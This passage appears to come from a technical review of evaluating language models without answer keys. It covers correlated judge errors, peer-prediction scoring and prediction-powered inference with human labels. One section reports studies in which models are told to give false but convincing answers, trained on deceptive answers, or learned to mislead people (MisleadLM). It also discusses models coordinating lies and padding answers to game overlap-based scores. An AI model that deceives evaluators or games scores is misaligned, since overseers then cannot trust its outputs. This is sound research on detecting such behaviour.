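People's errors are correlated too. The nine-judge study estimated that ten human labels per item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models' verdicts. However, it drew those labels at random from the hundred available for each item and didn't follow individual people across items, so the correlation comes only from some items being more disputed than others. Habits that raters share across items would not show up as correlation, and habits common to most people would count as the correct answer. The human figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how much independence is lost to ambiguity alone, and the models lost considerably more.

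Judges can also appear to make the same mistakes because they weren't told what the human raters were told. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary judges with Jev, a model that gives only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They expected the different designs to produce different mistakes, but on rating scales the ordinary judges repeated Jev's most confident errors in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

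Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. The judges were also harsher than the raters on most of the rating tasks, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. If so, some of these shared errors came from a gap in the rubric that someone could fix by adding the conventions.

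### Shared errors on questions with definite answers

Disputed labels aren't the main cause of shared mistakes on questions with a single correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on estimating numerical quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors. At that correlation, one answer from each of 30 models would be worth only 1.65 independent answers. An audit of the answer key found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the items, but removing those items changed the average shared error by only 5.3%.

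*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to pick a correct answer that some model had given.

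A vote can't pick a correct answer that no model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%, with a margin from 3.0% to 8.1%) and on 7.9% of programming tasks. A program graded both tests, although a few of the 17 may be errors in the answer key. On graduate-level science questions with the answer options removed, a panel of five judges found that all the models failed on 12.7%. Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures, since at least one of dozens of models is likely to guess the right option.

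Chen also proved that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail. A small example shows why. Suppose three models each get half the questions wrong and no two of them have correlated errors, so the formula gives three effective votes. Each of these cases fits that description:

- On every question, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, and the four possible patterns are equally common. A majority vote is right 75% of the time.
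- On every question, either all three are right or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally common patterns. A majority vote is right only 25% of the time.

The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning about a panel, but it can't predict the panel's accuracy. In Chen's mathematics test, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that the language models would all fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the actual rate.

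*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on reasoning problems, a panel of different models can choose correct answers more often than one equally accurate model asked repeatedly, because a single model tends to repeat its own errors. The panel's advantage depended on how different the models' errors were.

### Choosing judges that make different mistakes

Using judges from different developers helps only a little to keep them from making the same mistakes. In the nine-judge study, pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

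Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may make little practical difference. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% would reduce it more, from 9.8% to 6.8%.

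Those two correlations are the averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, when the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. Another way of reading the verdicts gave a slightly higher share across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

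Measuring the judges' errors directly works better than relying on company names. Li and colleagues started with a panel of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing up to two of them. They looked for the panel with the most varied errors among those that were more accurate than the original. They did this for both panel sizes on the three language tasks and a test of toxic comments. In all eight cases they found a panel that was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between fifteenth and last.

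In one case, the researchers replaced two members of a seven-judge panel, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max, the best and fourth-best judges on SNLI, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and 32nd. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%. The two strong judges had mostly given the same answers as the others, while the weak ones made different mistakes that the majority could outvote.

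These gains may be partly luck. The researchers compared thousands of panels and measured the winners on the same 1,000 items they had used to choose them. On 1,000 items, a gain of 0.1 points is a difference of one item. The method and the calculation of $\phi$ also both require labels, so an evaluator without any would have to choose the panel on a surrogate dataset.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to choose a panel of models without labels. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare the responses. If two responses take up less space when compressed together than their length and characters would suggest, they share patterns in how they are written. Models whose responses shared fewer patterns gave the same wrong answer less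 often on ten unrelated benchmarks, including mathematics and science. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

When panels of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for varied writing patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. Because the comparison held ability constant, it doesn't show that varied panels would beat a panel of the strongest models. But it is encouraging that a measure based only on ordinary text could find models that make different mistakes.

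After choosing a panel, an evaluator can still detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana give two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, because one of the claims must be false. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

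The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are then consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can catch far fewer when models have learned to answer opposite claims consistently.

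## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other models' answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps an observer predict what others will say. Scoring by agreement instead rewards a model for matching the others, even when they all share a mistake. Economists developed peer prediction to pay people for honest opinions that nobody could check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to evaluate and train language models without an answer key.

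### Paying people for honest reports

Suppose a website pays customers for rating a product good or bad, and pays more if the next customer's rating matches. A customer who has a bad experience with a popular product can then expect to earn more by reporting a good one, since the next customer will probably like it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed that the website instead use each rating to update its prediction of another customer's rating, and pay the customer who gave the rating according to how accurate the updated prediction turns out to be.

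In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Customers have a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. After one bad experience, the chance that the next customer has a good one is 54%. After a good experience, it is 71%. The website pays the logarithm of the probability that its prediction gave to the next customer's actual rating. If the unhappy customer reports honestly, her expected score is

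$$0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 = -0.69$$

If she claims to be happy, the website predicts a good rating with 71% probability, and her expected score is

$$0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 = -0.75$$

She therefore does better by being honest, even though her rating is more likely to match the next one if she lies.

This works if the other customers are honest too. If they all report a good experience whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, which is better than an honest customer scores on average when everyone is honest. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* shows that such failures are unavoidable when raters can coordinate on something easy to observe, such as a picture of the item, instead of evaluating the item carefully.

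The website also needs the probability of each rating in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) avoids this by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

A puzzle from Qiu and colleagues' conference slides shows why this scoring method can favor a correct minority. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, and the solver must say how many times it rotates. The correct answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds one rotation to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. People who know the answer is 4 can guess that many others will say 3, but people who say 3 rarely expect anyone to say 4. If 30% of a group answer 4 and the group predicted 15% on average, the correct answer is twice as common as expected and earns a high score.

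An evaluator could ask two models to predict each other's answers. The better-informed model should be able to predict the other's answers, but the other shouldn't be able to predict its answers. However, a dishonest model could win by giving random answers, which no model can predict, while still predicting the other's answers as well as it can. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the two models only give answers and use a third model to make the predictions.

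### Source, target and expert

In each round of the algorithm, one of the models under evaluation is the source, whose answer receives a score, and another is the target. A separate language model, called the expert, predicts the target's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps evaluate.

1. The source and the target answer the question separately.
2. The expert reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, which show how the target tends to respond. It then reads the new question and the source's answer.
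3. A program calculates the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer, one piece of text at a time.
4. The program repeats the calculation without showing the expert any of the source's answers.
5. The source's score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \ln P(\text{target's answer})$$

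Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25 without seeing a source's answer. If reading one source's answer raises this to 0.60, that source scores ln(0.60/0.25) = 0.88. A source whose answer raises it only to 0.30 scores 0.18, and one whose misleading answer lowers it to 0.10 scores −0.92. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of models and every expert, then averages each model's scores as a source.

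Subtracting the second term removes the reward for always giving the same answer. If every model always answered "good", the expert would predict this without help, and every model would score zero.

Because the answers include the models' reasoning and often run to hundreds of words, the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does. A run with 37,000 questions, two 8-billion-parameter models and a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge grading one model. The scores are relative, so they can show that one model did better than another but not what share of questions either got right.

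### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all the models, including the experts, have the same prior, meaning that they assign the same initial probability to each combination of answers. If every model acts to maximize its expected score, honest answers are then an equilibrium, because no model can raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest. This property is called incentive compatibility. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

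The proof relies on the fact that a source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

Changing an answer can't make it more informative about the other models' answers than what the model originally knew. For the 90% and 80% accurate models in the earlier yes/no example, the mutual information is 0.12 nats if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. If the first model reverses a random fifth of its answers, this falls to 0.04 nats.

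If all the models reversed every answer and the expert learned to expect it, the mutual information would still be 0.12. So the theorem doesn't rule out a group that consistently lies, just as the three-model formula can't distinguish models that are usually right from models that are usually wrong. "Honest" also means only that a model reports what it believes, so a model that believes the circle rotates three times is honest when it answers 3.

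Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem allows their priors to differ, provided that the priors of both participants and experts are independent draws from one population and don't differ without limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a model can gain at most a small amount $\epsilon$ by lying. The theorem holds with probability $1-\delta$ if the numbers of experts $m$ and participants $n$ satisfy

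$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

$I_0$ limits how much one model's answer can reveal about another's, $L_0$ limits how far two models' priors can differ, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. If learning one answer or switching to another model's prior can change a probability by at most a factor of ten, $I_0$ and $L_0$ are both 2.3. With these values, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 3,600 participants and as many experts for questions with four options. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, it requires more than 3.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. The researchers' experiments used only a few models.

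### Training against deception

The theorems concern models that try to maximize their scores, so training is the most direct test of them. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each pair. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. This second round recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

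The questions covered 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy. Three of the four copies of Llama were honest, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if most were deceptive.

### Weak experts facing deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues also used peer prediction to detect deception without training the models on the score. They instructed some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers, and they filtered out any admission that an answer was false. They measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary judge, the judge's ratings did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the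 expert.

Peer prediction often worked better with a smaller expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who knows little depends more on the informant's testimony than one who can work out much of the case alone, so a truthful informant helps more and a lying one does more damage.

The results for individual pairs of models are less consistent. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one, so 50% is chance. The margins of error are at most one percentage point.

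| Expert | Mistral 7B answers | Qwen2.5 7B answers | Qwen2.5 1.5B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.2 | 44.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.8 | 76.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74.4 | 80.3 | 74.3 |
| SmolLM 360M | 71.7 | 78.5 | 65.5 |

The highest figure, 80.6%, comes from an expert larger than the models it evaluated. But the size gap alone is a poor guide to which expert to use, since a 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance on a 7-billion-parameter model, while a smaller expert from the same family did well. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a surrogate dataset, so an evaluator still needs a small set of questions with known answers.

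Models told to lie may behave differently from models that learn to mislead in training, so the researchers also tested MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people during training on human feedback. Smaller experts again resisted its deception better than larger ones.

### Ranking ordinary models

Most evaluators want to compare models that nobody has trained on a peer prediction score. Qiu and colleagues concede that the theory alone gives no reason to expect the score to work for such models. They tried it because training on the score hardly changed an ordinary Llama, which suggests that its answers were already close to what the score rewards.

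With Mistral 7B as the expert, Llama 3.1 405B tended to score higher than the 70B version, which tended to score higher than the 8B version. These models differ so much in size that a cruder method might also have ranked them correctly. The researchers also calculated each model's average score and accuracy in each of the 85 subjects, and the correlation between the two was 0.50. It was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

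Results for individual answers were weaker. The next table shows how closely the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

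Peer prediction did better than judging with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. The best judge also did better than the best expert, so on these answers a 7-billion-parameter model was more useful as a judge than as an expert. With an expert of that size, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome. This comparison does lower the maximum possible correlation, but only from 1 to about 0.8 when scores are bell-shaped and half the answers are correct. It also can't explain the negative correlations.

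A scoring rule can reward honesty and still measure quality badly. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested this using simulations and real grades from students who graded one another's work. Most of the peer prediction methods they tried were worse than simple baselines at identifying which students graded well. The methods that measured quality best were also the easiest to exploit, although adding a statistical model of how students grade made some methods both more accurate and harder to exploit.

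Part of the problem is chance. Each student grades only a few assignments, so a scoring rule that is fair on average can still give a careful grader a bad mark. Chance matters less for language models, because an evaluator can average their scores over thousands of questions, but averaging would not remove any consistent bias.

### When the other models share a misconception

Models with the same misconception can predict one another's answers well, as the circle puzzle shows. Suppose three models answer 3 and a fourth correctly answers 4. Before reading any of their answers, the expert gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and "4" a probability of 0.1. After reading an answer of 3, it changes these to 0.8 and 0.05. Each model that answered 3 gains 0.47 for each of the two models it agrees with and loses 0.69 for the one it doesn't, so its average score is 0.08.

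The correct model's score depends on how its answer changes the expert's prediction. If the expert infers from the explanation why the others would give the obvious wrong answer, it might raise the probability of "3" to 0.6. The correct model then scores 0.18 and ranks first. But if the expert accepts the answer as correct and lowers the probability of "3" to 0.3, the correct model scores −0.51 and ranks last. Peer prediction can therefore reward a correct minority only if the expert can anticipate the majority's mistake. This may be difficult for a weak expert, even one that is good at detecting deliberate lies.

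Qiu and colleagues address a similar objection, that their method only measures how similar an answer is to the majority's. They repeated the deception test with three honest and three deceptive models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, so that neither side had a majority and models on the same side came from different developers. Smaller experts still resisted deception better, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. However, the test compared models trying to be right with models trying to be wrong. It did not cover misconceptions shared by models that are all trying to be right, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes when such misconceptions are involved.

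In other tests, the ranking depended on how many models in the group were deceptive. When four copies of Llama were scored with Mistral 7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher if only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher if two or three were. With a smaller expert, SmolLM 360M, honest copies still scored higher when half the copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. In all these groups, switching one copy from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same raised that copy's score on average. This supports the theory about incentives, but a ranking compares different models' scores, and deceptive models could still rank higher.

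The score may also fail to reward knowledge that only one model has. Qiu and colleagues note in their slides that a model gains nothing by reporting information that doesn't help predict another model's answer. The strongest model in a group is the most likely to have such information, so the score could miss what makes it better. The researchers suggest using a large and varied group, so that a model can't be sure that no other model knows the same thing. They suggest the same remedy for models that coordinate their lies, but describe both remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

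These problems also affect training. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which several models answer a question in turn and the last one combines their answers. The method weights the training of the other models by how informative their answers are about the combined answer. If the models share a mistake, the combined answer may contain it and pass it on through training.

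### Comparing answers with human-written references

The same difference in log probabilities can compare a model's writing with existing human writing. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses it to score reviews of research papers, for which no correct answer exists. The score, GEM, measures how much a model's review helps another model predict a human's review of the same paper. The human review has to contain some independent information about the paper, but it doesn't have to be especially good.

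Two reviews of the same paper resemble each other even if both are useless, because they share its subject and the usual style of reviews. GPT-4o therefore rewrites both reviews in a standard style first. A second version of the score, GEM-S, also shows the predicting model the paper's abstract $z$. For a model's review $x$ and a human review $y$, the score is

$$\text{GEM-S} = \ln P(y \mid x, z) - \ln P(y \mid z)$$

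A review that only repeats the abstract then gains almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough papers and accurate probability estimates, a reviewer whose reviews are a noisier version of another's can't get a clearly higher average score. The proof doesn't cover two reviewers who notice different things. They also tested the scores on about 180 student reviews of project proposals, using other students' reviews as references. The rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o as an ordinary judge.

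The judge's scores were easier to inflate than GEM or GEM-S. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised the judge's scores by 0.1 standard deviations and didn't raise GEM or GEM-S. Replacing human reviews with ones invented from the abstract alone raised the judge's scores by 0.72 standard deviations and lowered GEM-S by 0.57. But the judge's scores were more sensitive to missing content. Deleting every other sentence lowered them by 1.29 standard deviations and GEM-S by 0.41.

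The choice of what to subtract can change the ranking. Several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models repeated strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, which human reviewers often leave out. When the predicting model also saw a summary of those points, the human reviewers scored highest.

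Unlike Qiu and colleagues' method, GEM needs references that contain original human information. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote every reference, it could unfairly get the highest score, because its reviews would best predict other reviews it wrote.

Both methods also require access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) avoid this requirement by asking a model whether two responses, such as two summaries, come from the same source document. The score is the share of matching pairs that the model recognizes plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus 1. If the model recognizes 90% of the matching pairs and rejects 70% of the mismatched pairs, the score is 0.6. Random guessing gives 0 on average.

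Robertson and Koyejo compared this score with an ordinary LLM judge on translations, summaries and reviews, using GPT-4o mini for both. They measured how well each method separated pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response was deliberately distorted or careless. The average AUC was 0.73 for the new score and 0.66 for the judge, even though the judge was also given reference material. On reviews of research papers, the new score's AUC was only 0.54, barely better than chance.

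Neither the theory nor the experiments cover a model that tries to make its answers overlap with other models' answers. Such a model could put as many names and figures from the source as possible into a summary, making it easy to match with another summary but tedious to read. Robertson and Koyejo concede that this could raise the score while lowering quality, and that preventing it probably requires additional quality checks.

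## Correcting model grades with a small number of human labels

Neither a peer prediction score nor a judge's average grade shows how far it is from a model's true success rate. To measure the gap, people have to grade at least some of the answers. A few hundred human labels can correct thousands of model grades, but there is a limit to how much labeling this saves.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

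Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the answer key. The models under test are all better than the judge. Each is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. On the 80% of questions where the key is correct, every model matches it. On the other 20% the key is wrong, so a model matches it only by making the same mistake. A model with a true accuracy of $a$ makes all its mistakes on these questions, so its score is

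$$0.8 + (1-a) = 1.8 - a$$

A model that is right 85% of the time scores 95%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 85%, and a perfect model would score 80%, the lowest of the three.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge always reverses the ranking. Real models may come close to this pattern, since earlier work they cite found that better classifiers tend to be right on most of the items that weaker ones get right. Their experiments also show that the pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more than their number. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the order of the ten best models changed a great deal, although Llama was right on 79% of the questions. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random, ranked models almost perfectly.

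### Judge bias and agreement

With $\alpha$ again the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts and $\beta$ the share of correct ones that it rejects, a model's average score minus its true score is

$$\text{judge bias} = \alpha(1-a) - \beta a$$

The first term counts wrong answers that pass and the second counts correct answers that fail.

People who use judges often report agreement instead, the share of verdicts that match those of human experts. If the experts are right, agreement equals $1 - \alpha(1-a) - \beta a$. Both kinds of mistake lower agreement, but they shift the score in opposite directions, so the same agreement can occur with very different biases. With 90% agreement, the score of a model that is right 80% of the time could be anywhere from 10 points too low to 10 points too high. In the yes/no example, agreement is 80% for both models, but one score is 10 points too high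 and the other 10 points too low. To be sure of correctly ranking two models that differ by two points, an evaluator would need agreement above 99% for each.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can also shift its bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the graded answers fixed and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts in the examples shown to the judge. Using mostly "yes" examples raised measured accuracy on a set of questions about videos by 26.8 points, but using mostly "no" examples did not lower it in the same way. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge's individual verdicts were still unreliable.

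### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures a judge's bias by having people grade some of the same answers, then subtracts that bias from the judge's average grade. Suppose a judge accepts 72% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. The evaluator draws another 400 answers at random, and both the judge and human experts grade them. The judge accepts 296 (74%) and the experts accept 268 (67%), so the judge's grades are 7 points too high on average. Subtracting 7 from 72 gives an estimate of 65%.

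The experts accepted 67% of the 400 answers. The estimate is lower because the judge accepted 74% of those answers but only 72% of the other 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to be slightly better than average.

If $g$ is a judge's grade and $h$ a human label, both 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate is

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j)$$

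where $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge grades and $n$ the number that people grade too. The second sum is the correction. On average the estimate equals the true success rate, however biased the judge is, provided the human labels are right and the labeled answers are a random sample. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-g)}{n}$$

Judge grades are easy to collect, so $N$ can be large enough to bring the first term close to zero. The second term depends on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer.

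Suppose the judge and the experts disagreed on 60 of the 400 answers. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of 3.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for the 400 human labels alone. The judge's uncorrected score has a margin of only 0.9 points, but it is about 7 points too high.

With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A later version therefore gives the judge's grades a weight $\lambda$:

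$$\hat a_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar g_{N} - \bar g_{n})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human label, $\bar g_N$ is the judge's average grade on the answers that only it graded, and $\bar g_n$ is its average on the labeled ones. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula. The best $\lambda$ never gives a larger variance than human labels alone, though evaluators have to estimate it from the data. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 65.7% with a margin of 3.5 points. Without the judge, experts would have to grade about 675 answers to reach that margin.

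To compare two models, an evaluator can apply the same correction to the difference between their scores on each question. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. People had scored all the translations, so the researchers could hide most of those scores and check the estimates against them. The 95% confidence intervals based only on grades from GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

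Gao and colleagues also show that, when judge grades are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and judge score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels. Both systems should translate the same texts, because using separate texts raised the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. In simulations with few labels, the standard significance test had a false positive rate above its stated 5%.

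### A separate correction for each model

Prediction-powered inference needs a new set of human labels for every model. An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, seems to avoid this. The evaluator estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ once and then calculates each model's accuracy from its judge score:

$$\hat a = \frac{\text{score} - \alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

If the error rates were the same for every model, one labeled set would be enough for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on mathematics and biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

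| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates shared by both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error rates estimated for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

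Sharing the error rates made both comparisons worse than no correction. In biology, the judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. The denominator $1-\alpha-\beta$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. With a denominator of 0.1, a one-point error in the judge's score becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

Prediction-powered inference was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but it overstated the gap so much that its interval missed the true value. With such a weak judge, the method relies almost entirely on the human labels, so an unrepresentative sample of labels may have caused the error. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and drawing weaker conclusions when the denominator is small. Separate error rates require human labels for each model, which removes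 much of the reduction in labeling that made shared rates attractive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which proposed the older correction for language models, found that this correction is more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of error rates and accuracy.

### The factor-of-two limit

The saving from any of these corrections depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones across a model's answers. Even with unlimited judge grades, the variance of the best estimate is

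$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n}$$

This is the variance from $n$ human labels alone, multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. The judge's grades account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation between answers, and only more human labels can reduce the error from the rest. An evaluator without a judge would therefore need $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many labels for the same precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more labels than this if the verdicts are pass or fail, people label a random sample, and the evaluator has no other information about the judge.

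They then prove that if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is at most 2.

A model that is right 90% of the time gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and a judge that is no more accurate gives at least 10 wrong verdicts on those answers. In the best case, it rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 correct ones. The 80 answers it accepts are then all correct, but so are half of the 20 it rejects, so its verdicts explain less than half of the variation in correctness.

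To estimate this model's accuracy within 3 points either way, an evaluator using only human labels needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

A factor of 2 would reduce the number of labels to 192, but at exactly 90% accuracy, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 4/9, so the minimum is about 213. If a label takes an expert an hour, using the judge saves at most about 170 hours. That is useful, but experts still have to grade hundreds of answers for each new model.

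The saving can be far smaller. If the judge in the yes/no example (80% accurate) supplies the answer key for a model that is 90% accurate and gets every question right that the judge does, the judge's grades save only 5 of the 384 labels. Dorner and colleagues show that in such cases the factor is never more than 1.125. High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving. A judge that rejects a random tenth of this model's answers agrees with the true verdicts 82% of the time and has no bias, but it saves no labels because its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are correct.

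### What judges save in practice

On MMLU, the factor was below 2, often far below, for every pair of judge and model except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers in place of human experts, the factor approached 2 for some models but never reached it. Chaganty and colleagues, who proposed an equivalent correction in 2018, found an improvement of only about 10% with the automatic metrics of that period.

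Judges can save more human labels if they give a probability that an answer is correct instead of a pass or fail. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the factor rose for every model on MMLU and slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B. It remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was better than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly worse.

Dorner and colleagues describe three ways around the limit:

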